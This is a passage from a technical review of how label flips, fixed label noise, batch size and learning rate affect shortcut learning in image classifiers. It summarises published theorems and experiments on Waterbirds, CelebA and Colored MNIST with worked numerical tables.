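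The core feature comes in two versions. The first is a single feature that always equals the label. The second consists of three cues, such as bill, neck and feet, of which exactly two are right in every image. A weight of 1 on each cue gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1 in favor of the correct label.

A weight w costs |w| times the mean square of its feature under SGD, and the square root of that under Adam. (The table leaves out constant factors.)

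| Perfect fit | Cost under SGD | Cost under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Single core feature | 1 | 1 |
| Three core cues | 3 | 3 |
| Shortcut, with the 50 exceptions memorised | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| All 1,000 images memorised | 2 | 44.7 |

If the core feature is a single number, the drift towards flatness favours it under both SGD and Adam. If it consists of three cues, the shortcut has the lower penalty under SGD, even including the penalty for memorising its exceptions. SGD with label noise could then move from a classifier that recognises birds to one that recognises backgrounds. Without exceptions, the shortcut's penalty would be 1 in both columns, which is lower than that of the three cues under Adam as well.

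Adam does better in the second version because memorising 50 images takes 50 separate weights, and the square root gives many small weights a large total penalty. This advantage depends on the size of the dataset. With 300 images and 15 exceptions, the shortcut's penalty under Adam is 2.7, which is again lower than the penalty for the three cues.

Even where the core cues have a lower penalty than the shortcut, Adam may not reach them. A classifier halfway between the shortcut solution and the three cues has a penalty of 5.1, which is higher than that of either solution. SGD has no such barrier. Since networks tend to learn the shortcut first, those trained with Adam could get stuck there.

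The scale of the features also matters, and here the comparison is more favourable to flips. Puli and colleagues showed that maximising the margin favours a shortcut with a larger scale, but in this model a feature's penalty under SGD rises in proportion to its scale. A shortcut three times as strong would have a penalty of 3.2 with its exceptions memorised, slightly more than that of the three cues.

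So flatness could help or harm, depending on how many separate features the network needs to recognise a bird. Real core features are probably more like the three cues than the single number. A background such as open water is probably closer to a single feature.

### Flips that hold back memorisation

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) approach the question by studying memorisation in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*. Their analysis is also closer to the procedure in the direct test, because it covers classification with flipped labels instead of regression with numerical noise on the target.

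Each artificial image has two patches. One contains the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by the image's label, which is +1 or −1. The other contains random noise ξ, drawn separately for each image and unrelated to the label. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches. During training, each label flips with probability ρ, independently at each step. Every step uses all n images instead of a mini-batch, so the flips are the only source of randomness once training has started.

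Gradient descent can only change a filter in the direction of the signal or of the training images' noise patches. At any time, a filter therefore equals its starting value plus

γ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

(up to a sign that depends on the class). The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and cᵢ measures how strongly it has memorised image i. Only γ helps classify new images, because their noise patches are different.

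Early in training both coefficients grow exponentially. The signal's growth rate is proportional to ‖μ‖², since the signal is present in every image. The growth rate of each cᵢ is proportional to σ²d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in a patch and σ² is the variance of the noise in each dimension. The factor 1/n arises because each noise patch occurs in only one of the n images. The first rate divided by the second is n · SNR², where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is ‖μ‖/(σ√d). Huang and colleagues study the case in which SNR is below about 1/√n, so memorisation grows faster.

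Their two theorems compare training with and without flips on the same data:

- Standard gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired, but the network still misclassifies at least 24% of new images.
- With flips, the training loss stays above a fixed level, but the error on new images is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which vanishes when d is much larger than n².

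Both hold with high probability if the noise rate is neither too close to zero nor too large.

The proof for label flips divides training into two stages. In the first, memorisation outgrows the signal, just as in standard training. In the second, an image that the network already classifies with a large margin causes only a small weight update when its label is correct, but a large update in the opposite direction when its label is flipped. Memorisation therefore stops growing and fluctuates around a constant level, while the signal continues to grow until it determines the predictions. Reaching that point takes longer than standard gradient descent needs to fit the training set.

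Random fluctuations from the flips can keep the signal coefficient γ growing after memorisation levels off. This explanation is heuristic and is not a step in the published proof. Each update in this network changes a coefficient by a percentage of its current value, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. The average push must therefore stay slightly positive for memorisation to stay level. The same push acts on γ, where the flips largely cancel out because all n images contribute to each step, so γ grows. If the pushes balanced on average for every image, the signal should stop growing too. Soft labels cause no fluctuations, so an image that has reached its best margin through memorisation no longer affects the signal.

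Huang and colleagues point out that flips and label smoothing can lead to different training dynamics even though their averages are equal. But their theorems don't cover label smoothing, and their experiments compare flips only with standard gradient descent, so it remains open whether soft labels would have done as well.

### Experiments on memorisation

To check the theory, Huang and colleagues trained the two-layer network on 200 artificial images with 2,000 dimensions per patch. Standard training reduced the training loss to almost zero, but the memorisation coefficients far exceeded the signal, and test accuracy was poor. With flips at a noise rate of ρ = 0.1, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5. Even a perfect classifier can't get below an average loss of 0.33 when 10% of labels are wrong. Memorisation levelled off, and test accuracy rose steadily. Noise rates of 0.3 and 0.4 also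 helped.

They also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. To vary the signal-to-noise ratio, they added random noise to the fine detail of the images and left the coarse structure unchanged. They trained for 5,000 epochs, using all the images in each step and a label noise rate of 0.2. Test accuracy was higher with flips than without them at every level of image noise, and the difference grew as the images became noisier.

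This agrees with the earlier finding that flips help most when images are scarce. The setting also favours flips, because the training set is small, training is very long and there is no mini-batch noise. The theorem's conditions are even further from ordinary practice, because d must be at least about n². For Waterbirds, which has 4,795 images, n² is about 23 million, while a typical 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 150,000 values.

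Huang and colleagues also surrounded handwritten zeros and ones with a border of random noise, and found that flips made the network learn more from the digits relative to the border. The border had no relation to the label, so a network could use it only to memorise individual images, and the experiment doesn't test how flips affect a background that correlates with the label. Such a shortcut is useful on most new images that resemble the training data, so the argument about memorisation doesn't apply to it. If the artificial images had a third patch that matched the label 95% of the time, flips would presumably let the network learn it for the same reason that they let it learn the signal.

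### Minority images without memorisation

Even so, limiting memorisation could weaken a shortcut indirectly. A network that relies on the background has a high loss on images of waterbirds on land. It can reduce that loss by memorising those images or by learning the core feature, which is what waterbirds look like. If the flips prevent memorisation, the network can reduce the loss only by learning the core feature.

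The shortcut also makes the classifier more likely to memorise minority images instead of learning the core feature. A classifier that makes the best possible use of a shortcut with 95% accuracy, and uses nothing else, gives the majority images a margin of 2.94, so they contribute little to learning the core feature. The pull towards the core feature, relative to the pull towards memorising a single minority image, is then a tenth of what it was at the start of training, with or without flips. In the patch model, this is like having a tenth of the training images, or about 480 instead of 4,795 on Waterbirds. A classifier that would easily learn the core feature in a dataset without a shortcut could therefore memorise instead in one with a shortcut, and flips would then change the outcome.

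Less favourably, the network may neither memorise the minority images nor learn the core feature, and so keep misclassifying those images. Flips weaken the training signal to correct these errors. Without flips, replacing the shortcut with a perfect core feature lowers the mean loss from 0.199 to 0. At ρ = 0.2, it lowers the expected loss only from 0.539 to 0.500, about a fifth as much. The gradient on the core feature's weight is also 40% smaller once the shortcut is fully learned. If the core feature is hard to learn or training is short, the remaining signal may be too weak for the network to learn it.

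This outcome would lower training accuracy but leave test accuracy about the same, because a network that has memorised 56 waterbirds on land is no better at recognising other waterbirds on land. The flips would do real harm only if they also slowed the learning of the core feature.

Measuring accuracy on the minority group's training images, using the correct labels, would show whether the flips lead the network to learn the core feature or only stop it from memorising. If the network learns the core feature, accuracy on new minority images should rise and come closer to accuracy on the training ones. If it only stops memorising, training accuracy should fall towards a test accuracy that has barely changed. In the direct test, accuracy on new photographs of blond men rose, but the general shift towards predicting "blond" may account for some of the increase.

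## Experiments with permanently wrong labels

With fixed flips, a large network can eventually memorise the wrong labels. Qiao and Low argue that this memorisation pushes ERM towards the shortcut, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues found for fresh flips.

### Why memorisation can favour a shortcut

Their argument concerns a linear classifier with far more inputs than training images. A few inputs carry the core feature, a few carry the shortcut, and thousands carry random detail that differs from image to image. The classifier can therefore fit any set of labels, right or wrong, by memorising the random detail. Among the possible fits, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the one with the smallest weights.

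Qiao and Low compare two ways to fit the training labels. The core fit uses the core feature and memorises every image with a flipped label. The shortcut fit uses the shortcut and memorises every image whose label disagrees with it. Let γ be the share of images in which the shortcut matches the true label, and let η be the fixed noise rate (not the learning rate). Out of n images, the core fit has to memorise nη and the shortcut fit n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η). For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, these counts are 1,000η and 10 + 980η.

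| Noise rate η | Memorised by the core fit | Memorised by the shortcut fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |

The difference shrinks because a flipped label on a minority image matches the shortcut. For example, a waterbird on land, once labeled "landbird", is no longer an exception for a classifier that uses only the background.

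Let C be the average amount that memorising one image adds to the squared size of the weights. The theorem states that, with high probability, the shortcut fit is the smaller of the two if

‖w_core‖² − ‖w_short‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

w_core denotes the core fit's weights on the core feature, and w_short denotes the shortcut fit's weights on the shortcut. The left side is large when the core feature needs much larger weights than the shortcut. In the example, the threshold on the right falls from 10C without noise to 8C at η = 0.1 and 5C at η = 0.25.

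This effect is fairly modest, because noise of 10% changes which fit is smaller only when the gap on the left is between 8C and 10C. If the gap is 12C, the shortcut fit is smaller with or without noise, and if it is 4C, the core fit is smaller at all three noise rates. The threshold also grows with n, so more data favours the core feature.

The theorem compares only two pure strategies, and Qiao and Low point out that a classifier using both features can have smaller weights than either strategy gives. So the theorem gives a condition under which training will not end at the pure core solution, but it doesn't determine how much the final classifier relies on the shortcut.

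The condition has no direct counterpart for fresh flips, because they leave no fixed set of labels to fit. With unlimited data, no image would appear twice, so fixed and fresh flips would be equivalent. Qiao and Low prove that the best classifier then stays the same for any noise rate below one half. The harm in their analysis therefore comes entirely from fitting a finite set of wrong labels.

### More errors without more reliance on the shortcut

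To illustrate the theorem, Qiao and Low trained a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial images, with five core inputs, five shortcut inputs and 3,000 inputs of random detail. The shortcut was right 99% of the time. Without label noise, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority groups. As label noise increased, its error rose much faster on the minority groups than on the majority groups. More training data reduced both errors.

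But minority error can rise without the classifier relying more on the shortcut. A squared-loss version of the model shows this. Suppose again that there are 1,000 images and the shortcut is right 99% of the time. The core feature and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, and the random detail is spread over 20,000 inputs with a total squared length of 100 per image. The table shows the approximate behaviour of the smallest weights that fit every training label.

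| Noise rate η | Shortcut weight / core weight | Error on new majority images | Error on new minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 1% | 33% |

The flips shrink the weights on the shortcut and the core feature by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so their ratio doesn't change. But the memorised details add random noise to the score of every new image. Minority images have small margins because the shortcut partly offsets the core feature, so this noise makes the model misclassify many of them.

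Qiao and Low used the logistic loss, and in their plots the decision boundary tilts towards the shortcut as the noise increases. Both effects are probably present in their simulation, but they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that reports only accuracy.

### Colored MNIST at five noise rates

On Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low varied the share of flipped labels from 0 to the standard 25%. They compared ERM with several methods that use the split of the training data into two sets, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM adds a penalty when rescaling the classifier's scores would lower the loss on either training set. In the test set, colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time.

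| Noise rate η | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy | Ceiling for shape alone | Flipped training labels fitted by ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 100% | |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 86.5% | 90% | 31.7% |
| 0.15 | 63.1% | 76.6% | 85% | 53.7% |
| 0.25 | 39.5% | 73.2% | 75% | 74.5% |

The ceiling assumes that the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, as in the original dataset. No method exceeded the ceiling at any noise rate, which fits that assumption.

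At η = 0.25, ERM's accuracy is below 50% on a two-class task, so it must be relying on colour. This could be due to memorisation or to the usual construction of the dataset, in which the flips weaken only shape's link with the label. Above η = 0.15, colour then predicts the training labels better than shape does, so ERM would rely on it even with unlimited data.

The rows for 0.05 and 0.1 are more informative, since shape is still the better predictor there. ERM falls short of the ceiling by 5.8 and 12.2 points, compared with 2.9 points without noise. The wrong labels therefore seem to do some extra harm, though much less than the full drop in accuracy. Flips like those Seo and colleagues used weaken the label's link with both the shortcut and the core feature, so Colored MNIST is a poor guide to the effect of such flips at high noise rates.

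IRM fitted only 26.8% of the flipped labels at η = 0.25, about a third as many as ERM. Qiao and Low attribute this to IRM's penalty, which reverses the update for an image once its margin passes a small threshold and so makes individual images hard to memorise. Fresh flips also reverse the average update at large margins. IRM's results therefore indirectly support the idea that limiting memorisation helps against a shortcut, at least when the network trains from scratch on simple images.

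### Waterbirds and CelebA with fixed flips

For the photographic datasets, Qiao and Low used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. All their methods, including ERM, drew the same number of images from each of the four groups in every training step. They also made two harder variants, Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, in which the methods train on only two mixed training sets. Each set has half of every majority group, but one has twice as many minority images as the other. The table shows the results for ERM.

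| Dataset | Worst group, η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | Average, η = 0 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% | 91.9% | 63.6% | 50.3% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 90.3% | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 50.2% | 93.5% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 91.9% | 76.2% | 60.3% |

Worst-group accuracy at η = 0.1 fell by 25 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, by 17 on Waterbirds+ and by 6 on CelebA+. The CelebA+ drop is less than twice its standard error, but the others are far too large to be chance. The drop was similar on a text dataset of online comments, from 89.8% to 67.9%.

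Average accuracy fell about as much as worst-group accuracy, or more. If the noise had mainly increased reliance on the background, worst-group accuracy should have fallen further than average accuracy, widening the gap between them. At η = 0.1 the gap narrowed on three of the four datasets and stayed the same on Waterbirds+, although some narrowing is unavoidable when all accuracies approach 50%. Fixed noise greatly reduced accuracy, but these results are weak evidence that it strengthened the shortcut.

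The damage is puzzlingly large. At η = 0.25, ERM averages 50.3% on Waterbirds, no better than random guessing, even though three quarters of the labels are still correct. Complete memorisation of the wrong labels can't explain this, because ERM had fitted only 58% of them at η = 0.25 and 33% at η = 0.1.

The way the noise was added to the data may be part of the answer. Qiao and Low write that they added it to the training environments (the separate training sets or groups) and chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, with early stopping. They don't say whether the validation and test labels stayed clean. If 10% of the Waterbirds test labels were wrong too, a classifier with a true accuracy of 91.9% would score 83.5%, which would account for 8 of the 28 points of lost average accuracy.

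Another possibility is that the groups were formed from the flipped labels, though the wording suggests the reverse order. At η = 0.1, about 350 mislabelled landbirds on land would then join some 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. Drawing equally from the four groups would repeat those 350 errors so often that landbirds on land would have the wrong label in 47% of their appearances instead of 10%. This would explain why the noise lowered average accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds but only 17 on Waterbirds+, where no group of this kind exists.

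Equal sampling encourages memorisation even when the groups are formed correctly. With 16 images drawn from each group at every step, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would be sampled about 1,400 times in the 5,000 training steps. Five or six of them would have a wrong label every time.

Qiao and Low found no clear advantage for the noise-resistant methods on photographs. IRM reached 58.8% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds at η = 0.1, slightly below ERM. Qiao and Low suggest that pre-training and data augmentation already limit memorisation, because the network needs fewer steps to reach a good solution.

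### An early phase without memorisation

The length of training should matter a great deal when flips are fixed. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses fixed flips in nearly the same two-patch model that Huang and colleagues used for fresh flips, where one patch contains the signal and the other contains noise unique to the image. The main difference is that the signal and the memorised details grow at comparable rates, whereas Huang and colleagues studied faster memorisation.

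Training then goes through two stages. In the first, the network learns the signal and classifies every training image by its true label, including those with flipped labels. In the second, the loss on the flipped images dominates the updates, and the network memorises a constant share of them. The test error is close to zero if training stops after the first stage, but at least half the noise rate if training continues until the training loss vanishes. If the two classes have different noise rates, the error in the second case is at least half the lower rate.

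That lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every image reuses the noise patch of some training image, with new noise of the same strength added. The paper calls these patches spurious features, but they are uncorrelated with the true label, so a background that predicts the correct label 95% of the time would behave differently.

The two stages also appeared when a VGG network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped images, measured against their wrong labels, first dropped, then rose to 100%. Heat maps showed the network using wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered background details at epochs 81 and 121.

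In this model, a short training run with fixed flips would do little harm. A shortcut such as the background complicates this, because a network that has learned it would process a correctly labelled waterbird on land much like a mislabelled landbird on land, and both labels contradict what it has learned so far. Stopping early would then keep the network from memorising the wrong labels, but could also keep it from learning anything from the minority images.

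### Explaining the opposite results

Seo and colleagues used only fresh flips, and Qiao and Low used only fixed ones. The two studies also differ in most other respects, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of redrawing the labels.

Memorisation is the most natural explanation, since a network can memorise fixed flips and theory suggests that fresh flips suppress memorisation. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, the behaviour of IRM on Colored MNIST and the two-stage analysis. It fits the results on photographs less well, because accuracy collapsed there even though ERM had fitted only a third of the wrong labels.

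The two studies also had very different baselines. Qiao and Low drew equally from all groups, which gave them a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA before they added any noise. Seo and colleagues started from 52.3% and 53.2%. A classifier that already relies little on the shortcut has little to gain from flips and can still lose accuracy to noise. Seo and colleagues also got mixed results when they added fresh flips to Group DRO. Qiao and Low ended at 61.4% and 63.1% with fixed flips, close to the 58.2% and 66.9% that Seo and colleagues got with fresh ones.

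A stronger baseline can't be the whole explanation, though. On Waterbirds+, ERM had no group labels to sample by, and fixed flips still lowered its worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

Model selection could also matter. Qiao and Low tried 20 random combinations of settings in each of three trials and kept the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, which makes the noise-free baseline hard to improve on. Seo and colleagues seem to have used one combination for each dataset. With less carefully chosen settings, flips may help simply by adding missing regularisation.

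One experiment could separate these explanations. It would train the same network on the same images with no flips, fixed flips and fresh flips at the same noise rate, once with class-balanced sampling and once with group-balanced sampling. The validation and test labels would stay clean, and all other settings would be the same across runs.

- If memorisation is the cause, fresh flips should beat fixed flips under both kinds of sampling. The runs should look alike in the first epoch and separate as the network starts to fit the fixed errors.
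- If the baseline is the cause, both kinds of flips should help with class-balanced sampling and hurt with group-balanced sampling.
- If model selection is the cause, repeating the experiment with separately tuned settings should remove most of the benefit of fresh flips.

Redrawing the labels every ten epochs would be a useful intermediate case. If memorisation matters, the result should fall between the results for fresh and fixed flips.

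### Methods that look for images with a high loss

Wrong labels cause a different problem for remedies such as Just Train Twice, which give more weight to the images that an ordinary first network misclassifies. With clean labels, a large share of those images belong to minority groups.

Random flips swamp this signal. CelebA has 162,770 training images, so a noise rate of 0.2 gives about 32,550 of them a wrong label, but only 1,387 of the images show blond men. About 277 of the blond men would be labelled "not blond", which is what a network that relies on gender would predict. If such a network misclassified every blond man and no other image, which is the ideal case for the method, it would disagree with the labels of about 33,400 images. Only 1,110 of these, or 3.3%, would be correctly labelled blond men. On Waterbirds at a rate of 0.1, the corresponding share is 32%.

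Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested this with Just Train Twice and with Learning from Failure, a method that trains two networks at once. One network is meant to absorb the shortcut, and each image's weight in training the other is

L_b/(L_b + L_d),

where L_b is the image's loss in the shortcut network and L_d its loss in the second network. Suppose the shortcut network is 95% confident in whatever the background suggests, and the second network is still undecided. An ordinary waterbird on water then has a weight of 0.07. A waterbird on land has a weight of 0.81, as intended, but so does a landbird on land that someone has mislabelled as a waterbird.

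As the noise rate rose in Ahn and Yun's experiments, Learning from Failure became worse than standard training on Colored MNIST and Just Train Twice became worse on Waterbirds, so both methods amplified the errors.

Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem either. Ahn and Yun found that standard methods for removing mislabelled images removed nearly all the wrong labels but also many of the minority images, since both are hard to learn. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) describes a related problem in data from several sources, where methods for handling wrong labels wrongly treat a change of source as label noise.

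Deliberate flips are easier to handle than annotation errors because the program still has the original labels. A method such as Just Train Twice could train its first network with fresh flips, then find mistakes by comparing the network's predictions with the original labels. The flipped images would then no longer crowd out the minority images among those mistakes.

### Scores that ignore the label

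As a remedy, Ahn and Yun propose scoring images without their labels, using the entropy of the shortcut network's prediction, −Σ p log p, which is high when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal. A mislabelled landbird on land still looks like a typical landbird, so the prediction is confident and its entropy is low. A waterbird on land gives the network conflicting evidence, so the entropy is higher. With two classes, a prediction of 95% has an entropy of 0.20 and a prediction of 60% has an entropy of 0.67, so an image with the second prediction would come up more than three times as often.

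The full method has three steps:

1. Train the shortcut network mainly on images with a low loss, which are mostly correctly labelled majority images.
2. Compute each image's entropy under that network.
3. Train the final network on images drawn in proportion to their entropy, using an existing method for handling wrong labels.

On a version of Colored MNIST in which 1% of the images lack their digit's usual colour and 10% of the labels are noisy, the method raised unbiased accuracy from 39.2% with standard training to 91.8%. On a set of action photographs, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.3%. The method depends on the network having low confidence in its predictions for minority images. A network that relies entirely on the background would be as confident about a waterbird on land as about any other bird.

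END, another method from 2022, also uses the network's uncertainty to find images without the shortcut and then shows it those images more often. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, END requires two full training runs and tends to do worse on clean data.

### Reweighting by optimal transport

That paper proposes POTER, a method that works without a shortcut network. It compares the training images with reference images of the same class, using features from a network trained only on ImageNet. The reference images are validation images with correct labels and known groups, weighted towards the minority groups.

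Optimal transport measures how far one collection of points has to move to match another. The calculation also gives each training image a score f for how much the total distance would grow if that image had more weight. POTER gives each image a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and trains once on the weighted images. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets a low weight because it is far from the real waterbirds on land with which it is compared.

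On Waterbirds without added noise, the two minority groups ended up with 36% of the total weight, although they make up 5% of the images. The next table shows worst-group accuracy with fixed random flips. AFR is a high-loss method that retrains only the last layer, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels using similar images.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
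| Waterbirds | 0 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| | 0.1 | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| | 0.2 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| | 0.3 | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | 0 | 89.3% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| | 0.1 | 66.9% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| | 0.2 | 59.5% | 67.7% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| | 0.3 | 54.8% | 58.8% | 70.2% | 78.2% |

Group DRO's drops at a noise rate of 0.1 are close to those Qiao and Low measured (from 84.9% to 61.9% on Waterbirds and from 87.6% to 63.0% on CelebA). The validation labels in this study were clean, so noisy validation labels can't be the only reason for a drop of this size. POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds with 30% of the training labels wrong, which shows that a ResNet-50 can still learn the core feature from such data if given suitable weights.

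The paper also tests noise that affects only the minority groups. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, because most of the similar images it used were mislabelled as well. POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

POTER needs much more information than random flips do. Its Waterbirds validation set has 133 correctly labelled waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, and whoever labels the groups has to know what the shortcut is.

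## Experiments with small batches and large learning rates

Like label flips, mini-batch sampling adds randomness to training. Even when every label is correct, each batch holds a different sample of images, so its update differs from the one the full training set would give. About two thirds of batches of 8 Waterbirds images contain no bird on a mismatched background, and in the remaining third such birds make up at least an eighth of the batch. In batches of 256, their share usually stays between 2% and 8%.

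When the learning rate is very small, the updates from successive batches add up to almost the same total as one large step on the full training set, so it hardly matters which images are in which batch. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, batches without huskies in snow should therefore help only when the learning rate is large enough.

### A penalty on uneven gradients

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out what larger steps do. If each image appears once per epoch, SGD on average follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on a modified loss:

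L(θ) + (η/4M) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(θ)‖²

Here L is the ordinary mean loss, η is the learning rate, M is the number of mini-batches in an epoch, and ∇Lₖ is the gradient on batch k, which sets the direction and size of that batch's update. The second term splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4M) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

The first part also exists in full-batch gradient descent. The second part penalises differences between batch gradients. It is about ηV/(4B), where η is the learning rate, V is the variance of the gradients of single images and B is the batch size, so it grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size.

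The formula assumes that η times M is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. They also tested the formula by adding the penalty to the loss, and found that a small learning rate then matched the test accuracy of a large one.

The next table uses the earlier two-feature classifier to show how this penalty applies to a shortcut. It compares two sets of weights that have the same mean loss when the shortcut is right in 95% of images.

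| | Relies on the shortcut | Uses only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight and shortcut weight | 1.25 and 1.75 | 2.31 and 0 |
| Mean loss | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Full-batch part, ‖∇L‖² | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Variance between images, V | 0.037 | 0.0016 |

In the first classifier, the minority images have large gradients that push the shortcut weight down, while the majority images push it up. These gradients nearly cancel over the full batch, so the full-batch term of the penalty, ‖∇L‖², is lower for this classifier than for the core classifier, but the variance term, V/B, is higher. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the two terms, so the core classifier has the lower penalty only in batches of about four images or fewer. Both classifiers' penalties are tiny compared with the loss in this small model, but a real network has millions of parameters and much larger gradients.

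### Batch sizes from 8 to 256

In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) prove for linear models that mini-batch SGD reduces reliance on a shortcut. Full-batch gradient descent does not reduce this reliance and may even increase it. Papernotes gives the details in an unofficial online summary with the same title.

The data has a core feature equal to the label and a shortcut of scale s, which is wrong in a share p of the images. A linear classifier trains on the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin. The theorems compare the shortcut weight after training with its value under infinitely small steps. For p below a third, a large enough s and enough images, and leaving out smaller error terms,

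- full-batch gradient descent raises the weight by at least Cη√(p(1 − p))
- SGD changes it by at most (C₁ − C₂s/B)η√(p(1 − p)), which is negative when the batch is small compared with s.

One SGD error term is of order 1/s and doesn't shrink with the learning rate, so the guarantee needs a shortcut of large scale. Papernotes also gives an upper limit on the batch size, proportional to s/(p(1 − p)), and concludes that stronger shortcuts need smaller batches. But the limit rises when s grows or p falls, which implies the opposite, so it is a poor guide to choosing a batch size.

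The experiments go well beyond linear models. For each batch size, Mirzaie and colleagues tried six learning rates and kept the highest worst-group accuracy. The shortcut was wrong in 5% of the training images. Domino images combine two pictures, one of which serves as the shortcut.

| Dataset | Batches of 8 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
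| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Domino | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

A batch size of 8 or 16 gives the best result on all five datasets. The trend is clearest on Domino and Waterbirds, where reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 adds 15.9 and 11.5 points, respectively. The trend is less convincing on CelebA, because the results for batch sizes 8 and 256 differ by only one point and the large range depends on one high value and one low one.

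Smaller batches also give more updates per epoch, 32 times as many with batches of 8 as with batches of 256. Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds that longer training alone can help the worst group, so a fair comparison would also need runs with equal numbers of updates.

With the learning rate fixed, smaller batches also raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it was 60.7% with batches of 8 and 53.7% with batches of 128, while average accuracy hardly changed. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points but average accuracy by 2.8, so the worst-group gain may have little to do with shortcuts.

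Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Worst-group accuracy kept rising with the learning rate even after average accuracy was close to its best, until training became unstable and both fell. Mirzaie and colleagues also found that networks with a smaller measured gradient penalty had higher worst-group accuracy, but part of that correlation is probably automatic. Misclassified minority images have large gradients, so a network that learns to classify them correctly will have a smaller penalty regardless of why it learned them.

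### Learning rates and confident mistakes

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate across a wider range of data and networks. Most of their tests use artificial shortcuts. In Double MNIST, for example, each image has a dim handwritten digit that determines the label and a brighter one that matches the label in 97.5% of the training images. Other tests use coloured digits, corrupted photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds.

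The networks generally trained until they fitted every training image, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Larger learning rates raised unbiased accuracy on the artificial datasets and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds. The tests on photographs used a pre-trained Swin Transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam, so the benefit isn't limited to plain SGD or convolutional networks.

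Unbiased accuracy differed by up to about 50 percentage points between the best and worst learning rates. On Colored MNIST, the difference was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Someone who already uses a sensible learning rate would gain less from tuning it.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates help by making the network confident in its mistakes. A network usually learns the shortcut first. With a large learning rate, its scores then grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on minority images, where it is wrong. Those images come to dominate the loss, as if they carried extra weight. A small learning rate creates less pressure to drop the shortcut, and the network can keep it while memorising the exceptions.

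If a network predicts by the shortcut and its scores are multiplied by k, the ratio of its loss on minority images to its loss on majority images provably grows roughly as k·e^(αk) for some α > 0. In experiments with a ResNet-18, the networks in which minority images reached the largest share of a batch's loss also had the highest unbiased accuracy. This fits the explanation, but the learning rate could have caused both the larger share and the higher accuracy.

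The result also goes against a suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates help by making margins more equal. On Double MNIST, the average losses of majority and minority images were further apart with a large learning rate than with a small one. On Colored MNIST there was little difference.

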